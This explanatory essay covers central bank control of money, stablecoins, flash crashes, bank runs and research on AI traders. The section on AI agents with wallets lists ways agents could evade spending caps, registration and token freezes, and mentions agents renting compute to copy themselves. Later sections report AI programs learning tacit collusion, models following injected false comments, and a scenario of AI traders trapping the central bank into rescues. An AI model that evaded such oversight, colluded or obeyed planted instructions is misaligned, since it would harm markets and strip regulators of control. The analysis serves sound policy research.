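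Woodford then supposed that banks stopped using the central bank for payments. The central bank could still leave a small stock of balances outstanding and pay 6 percent on them. No bank would lend to anyone else for less, and none would pay more for an equally safe loan. A private company can't set a rate this way because the value of its promises depends on the market. The central bank can because a New Zealand dollar held there is, by definition, the dollar that contracts refer to, so it is always worth one New Zealand dollar.

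Friedman accepted that the corridor worked. In *Decoupling at the Margin* (2000), he argued that New Zealand's central bank could get by with tiny trades only because banks believed it could make enormous ones. He also repeated his worry that, although a central bank will always control some interest rate, that rate might lose its connection to the ones households and firms pay. The US government was then on course to repay all its debt. Friedman wrote that when only $100,000 of long-term Treasury bonds remained, the Fed could easily push their yield to zero without making anyone's mortgage cheaper.

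### What happened after 2008

By 2024, when Friedman's 25 years ended, American settlement balances had grown instead of shrinking. They rose from less than $50 billion before the 2008 crisis to a peak of more than $4 trillion in 2021. The Fed began paying interest on them in October 2008. The economist Peter Ireland explains that this made banks willing to hold far more of them and let the Fed lend in the emergency without pushing up prices.

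The Fed kept control of short-term rates. Between March 2022 and July 2023 it raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 5 percent while banks held over $3 trillion in balances at the Fed, and market rates followed. Goodhart's point about losses also proved correct. In 2023 the Fed lost about $114 billion, mainly because it paid more on those balances and on overnight deposits than it earned on bonds it had bought when yields were low.

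Plentiful balances may still weaken interest rate policy. In a model by Piazzesi, Roger and Schneider, the policy is more powerful when balances are scarce, because a higher rate then also makes it more expensive for banks to manage their payments, so they create less money.

These years are good evidence for Woodford's claim that a central bank can raise rates without rationing its money. They are weaker evidence on Friedman's fear, because payments never moved away from central bank money. Card companies still pay shops through banks, and CHIPS still relies on money at the Fed. The law also helped keep demand for central bank money high, as Goodhart would have expected. Since the crisis, regulators have required large banks to hold enough safe assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals, and settlement balances count towards the total.

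### When people abandon the currency

In practice, people have mostly bypassed central bank money in a simpler way, by abandoning the national currency. Zimbabwe is an extreme case. Its central bank printed money to pay for government spending, and by July 2008 official inflation had reached 231 million percent a year. Shops and workers began to insist on American dollars or South African rand, and early in 2009 the government legalized the use of foreign currencies. When it withdrew the old currency in 2015, it paid one American dollar for every 35 quadrillion Zimbabwean dollars.

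Throughout 2008 the central bank kept its monopoly on Zimbabwean dollars and could set any interest rate on them. The state also had every legal power that Goodhart thought would protect a central bank. But he had noted an exception for hyperinflation, when sellers refuse the legal currency and buyers don't bother to call in the law. Woodford's argument about the meaning of a dollar was still true in Zimbabwe, but few people were still writing contracts in Zimbabwean dollars.

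Partial dollarisation is more common and weakens a central bank to varying degrees. In 2000 about 80 percent of bank loans in Peru were in American dollars, a legacy of hyperinflation a decade earlier. If Peru's central bank raised its policy rate by two percentage points and only the rates on local-currency loans rose with it, the average cost of borrowing would rise by 0.4 points. Cutting rates was also risky, because a fall in the currency would increase what dollar borrowers owed in local terms.

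Peru later brought dollar lending down to less than a third of the total. Inflation stayed low for years, and the central bank made dollar deposits more expensive for banks by requiring larger reserves against them. A central bank can persuade people to return to its currency, but in Peru this took about two decades. Zimbabwe has introduced new currencies several times to try to achieve this, but most payments there were still in US dollars in 2024.

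### Tokens that stand for dollars

Zimbabweans needed paper dollars, which are hard to obtain and easy to steal. Stablecoins remove much of that difficulty. Liang and Neiman (2026) describe them as digital assets that people hold and transfer on open electronic ledgers and that issuers back with other assets to keep their value stable. Nearly all are denominated in dollars. The total value of stablecoins passed $300 billion in autumn 2025, about 2 percent of the $15 trillion in dollars that the economist Kenneth Rogoff estimates people and institutions hold outside the United States.

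Suppose an importer in a country with high inflation buys $1,000 of tokens with local money. The issuer backs them with $1,000 of safe assets, such as Treasury bills. The importer sends the tokens to a supplier, who uses them to pay someone else. Neither payment moves settlement balances at any central bank. Friedman imagined almost the same arrangement for the subway card, except that the operator could have issued more credit than it had money to cover.

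American law now tries to prevent that. The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires full backing and, according to Acharya (2026), timely redemption. It also limits issuers to little beyond issuing tokens, redeeming them and managing the backing. Aronoff, Calabia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins*, point out that good backing may not be enough, because an issuer facing heavy withdrawals has to turn Treasury bills into cash, and the markets it relies on to do so can stop functioning. Harris and Rogoff (2026), in *Stablecoins and the Dollar*, liken the new rules more to America's chaotic "free banking" era of 1837 to 1863 than to the steadier system that followed.

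The tokens bypass the Fed only to a limited extent, because they are promises of dollars, the bills behind them earn a rate close to the Fed's, and redeeming the tokens requires a bank payment. Splitting payments between separate systems may even increase banks' need for central bank money. OMFIF's *Innovation raises the sovereignty premium* (2026) reports an illustrative model by Duffie in which moving 10 percent of activity to a separate, incompatible system raises demand for settlement balances by roughly 30 percent.

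The importer's own central bank has lost more, because the payment no longer goes through its books or uses its currency. *Financial Innovation and the International Monetary System* (Liao, Prasad and Zhang, 2026), presented at Jackson Hole in August 2026, argues that this shift could reinforce itself. Easier access to dollars would increase demand for dollar bonds, making them easier to trade and cheaper to issue, so more companies in poorer countries would borrow in dollars and fewer in their own currencies. Liao works for Circle, which issues one of the largest stablecoins, as Axios' *The case for the U.S. dollar's digital edge* (2026) notes. But the paper also warns that other countries would become more exposed to American policy, and that easy demand for Treasury debt could weaken budget discipline in Washington.

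Much of this is still a prediction from a model. Mann (2026) notes in *Financial innovation, dollar dominance and their UK monetary policy implications* that the model leaves out institutions, political stability and trust, which also affect which currency people want. Pablo Hernández de Cos, head of the Bank for International Settlements, doubts that stablecoins can work as a means of payment at scale, according to Kitco's *Stablecoins not a credible means of payment at scale, BIS chief says* (2026). He would leave most everyday payments to digital versions of bank deposits, which settle in central bank money.

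Weak currencies are in danger even if the model is wrong. Georgieva (2026), in *Navigating a Financially More Fluid World*, warned that stablecoins make it easier to abandon a national currency and to evade controls on moving money abroad, which about a quarter of IMF members still rely on. Malaysia's 1998 controls worked by forcing all ringgit sales through approved firms. A Malaysian with a stablecoin wallet on her phone could have bypassed those firms by finding one willing buyer for her ringgit.

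### AI agents with wallets

Payment systems could also give officials some control over AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks without needing approval for each step. An agent that can pay can hire people, buy advertising or rent computers to run more copies of itself. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Peter Denton proposed using the companies that carry payments as a chokepoint.

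Owners would have to register any wallet that an agent controls. Regulators could cap the agent's spending, restrict what it buys and have unusual payments flagged. The authorities would also prepare a power to cut agents off in high-risk situations. People's own accounts would stay as they are. Denton likes that officials could relax these rules if agents turned out to be harmless, and he argues that enforcement, like that against money laundering, doesn't have to be perfect.

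Spending caps are the easiest part to evade. Someone with a thousand wallets, each limited to $500 a day, can still spend $500,000 a day. The limit would have to apply to the owner, and regulators would have to know who that was. An owner can also let an agent use the owner's own bank account. Denton mentions a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. A payment company can see the account and the amount, but it can't easily tell whether a person or a machine decided to buy the eggs.

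On cryptocurrency, Denton answers that most buying and hiring still runs through regulated finance, so agents must at some point convert their tokens into ordinary money, and officials can watch the places where they do it. This described 2025 reasonably well, but the argument gets weaker as more sellers accept tokens. An agent that earns stablecoins for writing software and spends them on computing never has to convert anything. In *Pushing the monetary frontier*, Hernández de Cos (2026) describes stablecoins as "bearer-like", meaning they work rather like cash, and says that wallets people hold themselves make it harder to keep out illicit payments.

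Stablecoins have a chokepoint of their own, as Denton expected. Their issuers can freeze tokens, and the GENIUS Act requires them to be able to. An agent could avoid this by using Bitcoin, which has no issuer, but it would have to accept large swings in price. Agents could also swap services or assets directly, much as King imagined computers doing. The computing power he thought was missing in 1999 is now cheap. Strangers would still need a reason to trust each other's assets, and avoiding that problem is a large part of why people use money.

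Registration would therefore work best for companies that want to obey the law, which will probably run most agents. It would do much less against owners or agents determined to hide. To reach them, officials would need something that agents must buy from sellers who are subject to the law. Jordan's tax rule was meant to serve this purpose for central bank money. Friedman expected innovators to outpace regulators in most cases, but thought the rule had a better chance than the alternatives. The nearest equivalent for agents is computing power, since large data centres are few and hard to conceal. Governments could forbid data centre owners to accept payment from unregistered wallets, though that would not stop an agent running on a computer its owner already has.

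## Runs and crashes faster than officials can decide

Officials need time to decide whether to cut off an AI agent's wallet, just as they do to decide whether to raise the policy rate. On 16 September 1992, British ministers took until an hour and a quarter after the usual announcement time to produce their first rate rise of the day. Since then, American shares and government bonds have each moved sharply and recovered before any committee could have met. Depositors have also pulled their money out of a large bank faster than its regulators could arrange a rescue.

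### The share crash of May 2010

At 2:42 pm on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares was down about 3.9 percent for the day. Five minutes later it had lost another 573 points and was down 9.16 percent, as Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that month. The exchanges had a rule for halting all share trading, but it required a fall of at least 10 percent, and after 2:30 pm even a 10 percent fall would not have triggered a halt.

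Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, later traced much of the selling to one program, which a fund company was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 50,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. High-speed trading firms bought some of these contracts but didn't want to keep them, so they sold them to one another. This reselling could double the volume to 100,000 without adding any buyers who meant to hold the contracts, and the program would then try to sell 9,000. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

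Then the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the futures reopened at about 1,056 and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The pause interrupted the loop and gave buyers a moment to notice how cheap the futures were. Share trading did not pause, and shares kept falling for about two minutes. Some traded at one cent, and that evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

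Officials had no part in stopping the crash of 6 May 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from twelve days after the crash, full findings from 30 September and recommendations from the following February.

Regulators then lowered the triggers for halting the whole share market to falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500, according to JD Supra. Either of the first two stops trading for 15 minutes if it comes before 3:25 pm, and the third ends trading for the day. The first trigger halted trading four times in March 2020. On 9 March the index fell 7 percent soon after the opening, and it still closed 7.6 percent down after the pause. A pause can stop trading programs from reacting to each other's trades, but it did not remove investors' reason for selling in March 2020, which was the pandemic.

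### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.02 percent at 9:33 am. Six minutes later it was 1.86 percent, and five minutes after that it was back up to 1.99. Five American agencies investigated and reported nine months later, in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), that they had found no single cause.

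Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30. Judging by past reactions, they should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but it fell by 0.11 in 25 minutes. The much sharper swing came an hour later, without any news. The yield's range for the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. Since 1998 it had covered a wider range on only three days, each with a major policy announcement, such as the joint rate cut by the world's main central banks in October 2008.

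Firms that trade their own money almost entirely by computer did more than half of the trading that day. Both these firms and the banks, which relied more on human traders, pulled back. The automated firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered to trade much smaller amounts. The banks moved their prices further apart and for short periods offered almost no bonds for sale. The amount of bonds on offer at posted prices fell to about a fifth of its usual level, while trading volume rose to six to ten times normal.

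Trading never stopped, and the electronic platforms for the bonds themselves had no automatic halt. Prices turned at about 9:39, when some large sell orders became visible in the futures market. The orders had been posted earlier, but traders there could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side, so the orders came into view only as prices climbed. Prices began to fall before reaching most of them. The agencies note that the two events coincided but do not say that the orders caused the turn. If they did, the market recovered because traders saw the orders, even though few were filled.

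### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, held about $173 billion of deposits at the end of 2022. After markets closed on Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise money by selling shares. On Thursday depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, according to the Fed's review of the failure. In 2008, depositors withdrew about $17 billion over ten days from Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail.

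The Fed could have created the money to meet every withdrawal, but it lends only against collateral. Silicon Valley Bank had placed little collateral with the Fed in advance, and it could not move enough there on Thursday night. In September 2022, British pension schemes also had the assets but could not deliver them in time. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday morning. On Sunday evening the federal authorities guaranteed all its deposits and announced a new lending scheme for other banks.

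| Event | How fast the market moved | What officials did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, May 2010 | 573 points on the Dow in five minutes | Nothing during the fall | A five-second automatic pause in futures, then buyers |
| Treasury bonds, October 2014 | 0.16 points down and most of the way back in about 11 minutes | Nothing during the swing | Unknown; large sell orders had just become visible |
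| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | $42 billion in a day, $100 billion expected the next | Closed the bank the next morning, guaranteed deposits two days later | The closure and the guarantee |

The first two events could end without officials stepping in because prices moved. A share that has lost half its value for no reason attracts buyers. A bank deposit keeps its full value until the bank fails, so no discount attracts new depositors, and existing depositors who wait only risk being last to withdraw. Stopping a run therefore usually requires someone to lend to the bank or close its doors.

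Closing Silicon Valley Bank worked partly because banks don't operate at weekends, so officials had about two and a half days in which depositors could do little. But the stablecoin issuer Circle held $3.3 billion of the reserves for its dollar token at the bank, and the token traded all weekend. It fell below 90 cents on Saturday and recovered only when officials announced the guarantee. If more money moves into forms that trade around the clock, officials will no longer have the weekend to decide what to do.

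### A model of who runs

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, revised 2025) models the decision that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors faced. Each investor either stays or runs (sells or withdraws). A crisis follows if the share of investors who run exceeds the financial system's strength, a number roughly between 0 and 1. An investor who runs ends up with 0, while one who stays pays a cost c, such as the cost of financing the position, and receives b if there is no crisis.

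As in Morris and Shin's model of currency attacks, each investor sees the system's strength with a small error, and the one on the borderline regards every share of runners as equally likely. If the strength is 0.4, she puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at 40 percent. Staying is just worth its cost when that chance times b equals c, so

threshold = c/b

If staying costs 1 and pays 2, the threshold is 0.5. A system weaker than that has a crisis and a stronger one survives.

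AI enters the model in three ways. First, it may read the state of the system more accurately, which leaves the threshold at 0.5 but makes behaviour near it more abrupt. Suppose the true strength is 0.52 and investors' readings are off by up to 0.1 either way. Forty percent of investors see a number below 0.5 and run, but the system survives. At a strength of 0.48, 60 percent run and it fails. If readings are off by at most 0.01, nobody runs at 0.52 and everybody runs at 0.48. Officials who watch for early withdrawals would then see none until the full run began.

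AI systems may also work from the same information, because firms buy data from the same few vendors and use similar models. As with currency pegs, heavy reliance on shared information can bring back Obstfeld's two outcomes, so that the system's survival depends on expectations alone.

The last channel is speed. Danielsson and Uthemann suppose that a person who tries to run gets out in time with probability p, while an AI system always does. If u is the AI share of investors,

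threshold = (c/b) × [(1 − u)p + u]

The expression in square brackets is the largest share of investors who can actually get out. People who try to leave and fail don't drain the system, so replacing them with AI systems lets more money escape. With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6:

| AI share | Largest share that can get out | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Half | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.5 |

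If the system's strength were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a crisis would rise from 30 to 50 percent.

The formula also applies to people. If people with banking apps got out nine times in ten, the threshold would be 0.45 without any AI, higher than in the half-AI market above. That fits the run on Silicon Valley Bank, where the runners were people with phones and much in common.

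In the policy paper *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) predict that crises which once took days or weeks will take minutes or hours. That is a plausible extension of their argument, but the model cannot estimate how long a crisis would take because its investors decide only once. It also leaves out bargain hunters, so it cannot reproduce the recoveries of 2010 and 2014. Finally, it assumes that every AI system can get out even when all of them run at once, but in a real market they could not all sell at a decent price.

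The largest omission is the central bank's response. Danielsson and Uthemann discuss it only later, in relation to policy, and argue that AI systems will be more likely to run if they expect a slow response. Suppose investors were sure that the central bank would replace the money withdrawn by a fifth of them before the system failed. A simple extension of the formula suggests that the threshold in an all-AI market would then fall from 0.5 to 0.3, the same as in a market with only people. The threshold would stay at 0.5 if the money arrived an hour too late.

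They also make an argument that does not depend on the formula. Firms come to trust AI on routine decisions, where it does well, and then give it larger ones. But each financial crisis differs from the last in its details, so AI would have the least relevant experience when the stakes were highest. The weakness in this argument is that people haven't seen each new crisis before either. AI is at a disadvantage only if people are better at reasoning from few examples, which was easier to assume a few years ago.

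### Do AI investors run together?

In *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave AI systems a similar choice. A fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can redeem early for 1 unit of money. Each early redemption forces the fund to sell 1.25 units of assets, which hurts those who stay. An investor who stays earns more if the economy, rated from 0 to 1 for strength, does well.

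At a strength of 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody else redeems but about 0.79 if the other 29 do, and breaks even if 20 others redeem. Everyone should redeem below a strength of 0.5 and stay above 0.77. Between those values, the right choice depends on how many others redeem.

The experiment compared two kinds of AI. The first was Q-learning, an older method in which a program tries actions, records the reward from each and gradually favours the better ones. These programs practised for 500,000 episodes in each of 25 training rounds. The second was DeepSeek's R1, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The researchers gave each of the 30 investors its own copy of the problem.

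The Q-learners all redeemed when the strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed invested when it was higher. But when the researchers added a chance that the fund would pay nothing, while keeping the average return the same, the programs redeemed far too often, even at strengths above 0.77. A few zero payouts lowered their estimates of the value of staying, and they then tried it too rarely to correct those estimates. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove once and then avoids even cold ones.

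The language models ignored that risk, as they should under the theory, because the average return was the same. They had trouble in the middle range, where some redeemed and others stayed. Their written reasoning showed that they split because, despite identical instructions, some expected the others to settle on the better outcome, some expected them to play safe, and some treated both as equally likely.

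Then the researchers hid the true strength and gave each model a slightly different estimate of it. The models no longer disagreed about how to reason. At a strength of 0.55, all 30 expected the others to redeem below some cut-off, and 16 redeemed while 14 stayed only because their estimates differed. When the estimates were very accurate, nearly all the models switched between staying and redeeming at about the same point.

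This result supports Danielsson and Uthemann's view of sharper information but challenges their view of shared information. They expect common data to help AI systems coordinate, yet these language models coordinated least when they all saw exactly the same number. The experiment also favoured the theory in one respect, because the models recognised the version with private estimates as a textbook problem and applied the textbook solution. In a real run, the payoffs aren't written out and investors can watch one another leave.

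In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining parts were still correlated across models, and the correlation was stronger between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

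Correlation limits what a firm or a regulator can gain by mixing models. If each model's unexplained trading has a variance of v and the average correlation between models is r, the variance of the average across N models is

(1 − r)v/N + rv

Only the first part of the variance shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimate v at 0.021 and the floor, rv, at 0.010. Ten independent models would cut the variance to about 0.002, but ten of these models would leave it at about 0.011, and a thousand would barely lower it further.

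They also ran a simulated market in which a share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each run used copies of a single model alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the proportion of AI traders rose, prices followed the true value more closely. The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all falsely claiming that the reported value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The proportion of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100 percent to 68 percent for Google's Gemini model and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is below the 50 percent expected by chance.

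The false comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so part of this result comes from the models following instructions. The simulated market also does not test the claim in the paper's title, since it compares only three models, all weaker than the best of late 2026. But the two halves of the experiment fit Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction that AI will smooth small shocks and amplify large ones. The outcome in Ross's market depends on whether the shared information is right, and officials may have only minutes to correct it if it is wrong.

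The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Ross and colleagues measured judgments about what a share is worth, while Anand and colleagues asked the models to guess what others would do. A run involves both kinds of judgment.

### Profits without an agreement

AI traders can also act alike in quiet markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders in an economic model with programs that learn by trial and error. In conference slides of the same title, Yang (2025) describes the setting as a repeated version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game. Nobody told the programs to cooperate and they could not communicate, but they learned to trade cautiously enough to earn more than they would have by competing.

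Two traders can each make more money if both buy less. For example, say both know that a share is worth 12 more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 4 shares and makes a profit of 16. If each buys only 3, each makes 18. But a trader who expects the other to buy 3 can buy 4.5 and make about 20, so restraint should break down.

Dou and colleagues find two ways that collusion between trading programs survives. In markets with little random trading and many investors who pay no attention to information, the programs learn to punish cheating. If the price moves so far that someone must have traded heavily, they all trade heavily for a while, which removes the gain from cheating. In other markets, they collude because of a flaw in how they learn. A program that loses money on a large trade through bad luck gives up on large trades too early.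 Since all the programs make this mistake, none of them competes hard. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the mistake raises the programs' profits.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement or intent. This objection to the word is fair, and it matters in law because regulators usually look for evidence that firms agreed. But the effect on prices is the same whatever one calls it. In the example, competing traders close two thirds of the gap between the price and the true value, while cautious ones close half. Central banks use market prices to learn what investors expect, so cautious trading would leave them with poorer information without their knowing it.

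### How much AI systems decide today

Computers already carry out most trading in the largest markets, but they mainly use older algorithms that follow narrow rules, such as the program that sold futures in 2010. Machine learning is common in lending. Upstart, an American online lender, reported in 2025 that it made about nine in ten of its loans without human involvement. Its system estimates whether a borrower will repay, but does not withdraw from a market or negotiate with a bank on its own.

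Evidence on more independent AI is thinner. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms in 2024, and three quarters were already using AI. Of the AI uses the firms reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The survey came before most of today's AI agents, so the fully autonomous share is probably higher now. It also counted each use equally regardless of how much money was involved, so an office chatbot counted as much as a trading system.

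The IMF reported in October 2024 that AI had featured in more than half of patent applications for algorithmic trading each year since 2020, up from 19 percent in 2017. It also found that within 15 seconds of the Fed publishing its minutes, share prices now tend to move in the direction that lasts, which is too fast for anyone to have read them. But patents only show what firms hope to build, and a fast price move doesn't show whether a person approved the trade. The Financial Stability Board said in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI use.

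In Danielsson and Uthemann's terms, the AI share is already high among minute-by-minute traders of shares and government bonds, if older algorithms count. Among bank depositors it was close to zero in March 2023. It would rise quickly if companies let AI agents manage their cash, because an agent told to keep the money safe could check every bank's share price all night and move the deposits before the treasurer woke up. No regulator publishes how much money agents can already move this way.

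## AI traders that understand the central bank better than it understands them

An AI agent that trades bonds for profit has to predict the central bank, while one that manages a company's cash only needs to judge whether a bank is safe. At Jackson Hole on 29 August 2026, Brunnermeier told central bankers that trading agents may come to predict them far better than they can predict the agents. He presented this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, not a forecast. He thinks the benefits of AI in finance, such as cheap personal advice and sharper supervision, will probably outweigh the risks.

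### More than private information

Some traders have always known things that others don't. Economists call this asymmetric information, and audits, disclosure rules and contracts exist largely to reduce it. Two traders may disagree about the Fed's next move because they have seen different figures, but both know what a rate rise is and roughly why the Fed would make one, so either could change the other's mind with evidence.

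Brunnermeier's "asymmetric understanding" is a different problem, in which one side can reliably predict how the other will respond to events and policy changes, while the other's best account of that side is systematically wrong. More facts would not help much, because the AI agent decides using a neural network whose workings nobody can fully translate into human reasons.

His main example is from the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Korean champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. They could see the whole board but lacked the program's way of judging positions. The asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out why the move was good.

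Brunnermeier's scenario requires AI traders that predict the central bank well and are hard for it to predict. Something can be poorly understood without being dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and the explanation did not change how they used it. Aspirin has stable effects and does not adapt to doctors. An unpredictable program also has no advantage if it can't predict anyone else.

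### How the advantage would work

A central bank publishes its speeches, minutes, forecasts and votes, and AI developers can train their systems on the whole record. Trading firms keep their systems private, so the central bank would know little about the AI traders it faced.

This would usually be harmless or even useful. Central banks want bond traders to anticipate their decisions, because long-term yields then move early and begin to tighten or ease borrowing conditions before the bank acts. It becomes a problem when traders and the central bank want different things, as when the bank is defending a peg or a yield, or when investors would profit from a rescue.

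The central bank would also learn less from prices. Suppose officials know from experience that traders push a bond's yield up by half a point for every point they add to their inflation forecast. When the yield rises by 0.25 points, officials can infer that expected inflation has gone up by half a point. If AI traders' response could be anything from a quarter of a point to a full point, the same rise might mean that expected inflation has gone up by anything from a quarter of a point to a full point. Economists could try to estimate the new relationship, but it might change with the next software update, or as soon as the central bank acted on the estimate.

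Prices also reflect traders' guesses about the central bank. Officials who look to the bond market for news about inflation may instead be seeing traders' reaction to their own last speech. To separate that reaction from news about inflation, they need to know how traders interpreted the speech, and Brunnermeier expects them to lose that knowledge.

The most serious step in his argument is the trap, in which traders arrange their positions so that the central bank has to help. Suppose a rescue does 10 units of harm, through higher inflation and riskier borrowing later, and the collapse of one fund does 4. The central bank would let that fund fail. But if three funds own the same bonds and would have to sell them at the same time, their collapse does at least 12 units of harm, so the central bank steps in. Even small funds that never talk to one another can set this trap, if each notices that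 it is more likely to be rescued when others would fail with it.

In 2022, the liability-driven investment (LDI) funds that British pension schemes used got into a position like this by accident. AI traders could search for such positions deliberately, including in places that officials' models leave out. Because nobody could read the traders' reasoning, officials might be unable to prove that they had sought the position on purpose.

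### How predictable are policymakers?

Routine decisions are already easy to predict. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates a Fed committee in which a language model plays each of the twelve voting members. Each member gets a biography, past views and the economic data available before the meeting. The members discuss the economy, then interest rates, and vote on a proposal from the chair.

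Across 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, the simulation missed the actual policy rate by an average of 0.083 percentage points. It correctly predicted whether the Fed would raise, cut or hold the rate 91 percent of the time. Always guessing "no change" would have been right 66 percent of the time, so the 74 meetings at which the Fed changed the rate are a fairer test. The simulation got the direction right in 92 percent of those.

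The language model does not seem to have simply remembered what the Fed did, although it could recall 97 percent of the decisions when asked directly. Its average error was almost the same for the 22 meetings held after its training data ended.

The simulation was least accurate in emergencies. On 15 March 2020 the Fed cut its rate by a full point, while the simulated committee cut by about a third of a point. In 2022 the simulated committee also tended to raise rates by half a point when the Fed raised them by three quarters. A trader setting a trap would mostly care about emergencies, but might only need to know that the Fed would help, not by how much. The simulation used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than the best available now.

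These results don't show that AI predicts decisions better than the market does. Kazinnik and Sinclair mainly compare their simulation with mechanical rules and the no-change guess, not with the prices of interest rate futures, which also predict most decisions well. But the simulation takes few resources to run, and financial firms are interested. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the AI unit of BNY, a large American bank, describe a similar simulated committee in *FedSight AI*.

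Traders could also use a simulated committee to rehearse attempts at persuasion. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated the July 2026 meeting with a president demanding a one-point rate cut. When only the chair was under pressure, the other members outvoted him and the result hardly changed. When every member knew of the demand, they lowered their own preferred rates, and the outcome fell by about 0.1 points. Rewording the demand made a small difference. A trader could in principle test thousands of public messages this way, though nobody knows whether real officials would respond as the simulated ones do.

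Evidence for the other half of the scenario, that officials can't understand AI traders, comes from much simpler programs. In *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the Atlanta Fed's transcript of a conference panel held in May, the finance professor Thierry Foucault described an experiment in which self-teaching algorithms set the price of an asset. The algorithms typically settled on uncompetitive prices. Foucault and his colleagues could easily describe their behavior but found it very hard to predict or explain.

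Another speaker on that panel, the investor Paul Kedrosky, had given language models seven thinly disguised financial crises, starting with the Great Depression. The models underreacted to the serious episodes and overreacted to trivial ones. Kedrosky called the work experimental. If the finding holds for newer models, AI traders and central banks may misread each other. That could cause a crash by accident, but AI traders that misjudge crises would not be good at causing one deliberately.

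### Rajan's objections

Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, responded to the paper at Jackson Hole. In his slides, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"* (Rajan, 2026), he first asks whether the contest is really between humans and AI, since both sides will have people and AI working together.

Brunnermeier thinks that traders keep their edge even if the central bank uses AI, since its record is public and theirs is not. But governments can give the central bank the legal right to see every large fund's positions and debts, and it would then know things that no trader knew. Better software would not give it that right over funds based abroad, as most of the LDI funds were in 2022.

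Rajan also doubts that people are much easier to read than machines. Central banks have never had access to a hedge fund manager's reasoning, and a manager's explanation may be as unreliable as a chatbot's. This is a good objection to the idea that opacity is new, but a weaker one to the claim that AI behaviour is less stable than human behaviour. Officials have centuries of evidence about how people panic, whereas AI traders that share a model can all change overnight when a company releases a new version.

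Rajan asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses. He takes this, along with the trading experiments by Anand and colleagues, as a sign that using varied models will reduce the danger of AI traders acting together. The rhyme is a weak test of this, since two traders can use different words and still both sell. Ross and colleagues also found that different models' trading errors were correlated.

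Firms may not keep their models varied, either. Three providers account for 44 percent of the outside AI models that British financial firms use, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Danielsson expects most institutions, including the authorities, to end up running the same few models. Brunnermeier proposes making models easy to swap, which would weaken the companies that sell them. Rajan points out that this could make the lack of variety worse, because interchangeable models may also produce similar decisions.

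Rajan argues that finance already has ways to handle agents that nobody understands. A lender who demands collateral doesn't need to know why a borrower might fail. A fund with enough of its own money can survive a fall in prices whether a war, a bad manager or a neural network caused it. Limits on size and borrowing also make it harder to trap the central bank into a rescue, because it can let a small fund with little debt take its losses.

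These protections depend on someone choosing the right numbers, and before the 2022 crisis the LDI funds had planned for too small a rise in yields. AI can also help firms find what the rules fail to count, as Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn. Even so, Rajan's defences work even if AI traders understand the central bank better than it understands them, and most already exist. Rajan thinks the bigger changes Brunnermeier proposes need more experience and debate first.

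### What central bankers made of it

Most officials at Jackson Hole had more urgent worries, according to Saphir, who covered the meeting for Reuters. They talked mostly about the Treasury's bond buybacks and Warsh's new way of communicating. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said that papers setting out stark alternatives could help start a robust conversation, a polite remark that stopped short of an endorsement. In his own speech, Warsh treated AI mainly as a question about productivity and jobs.

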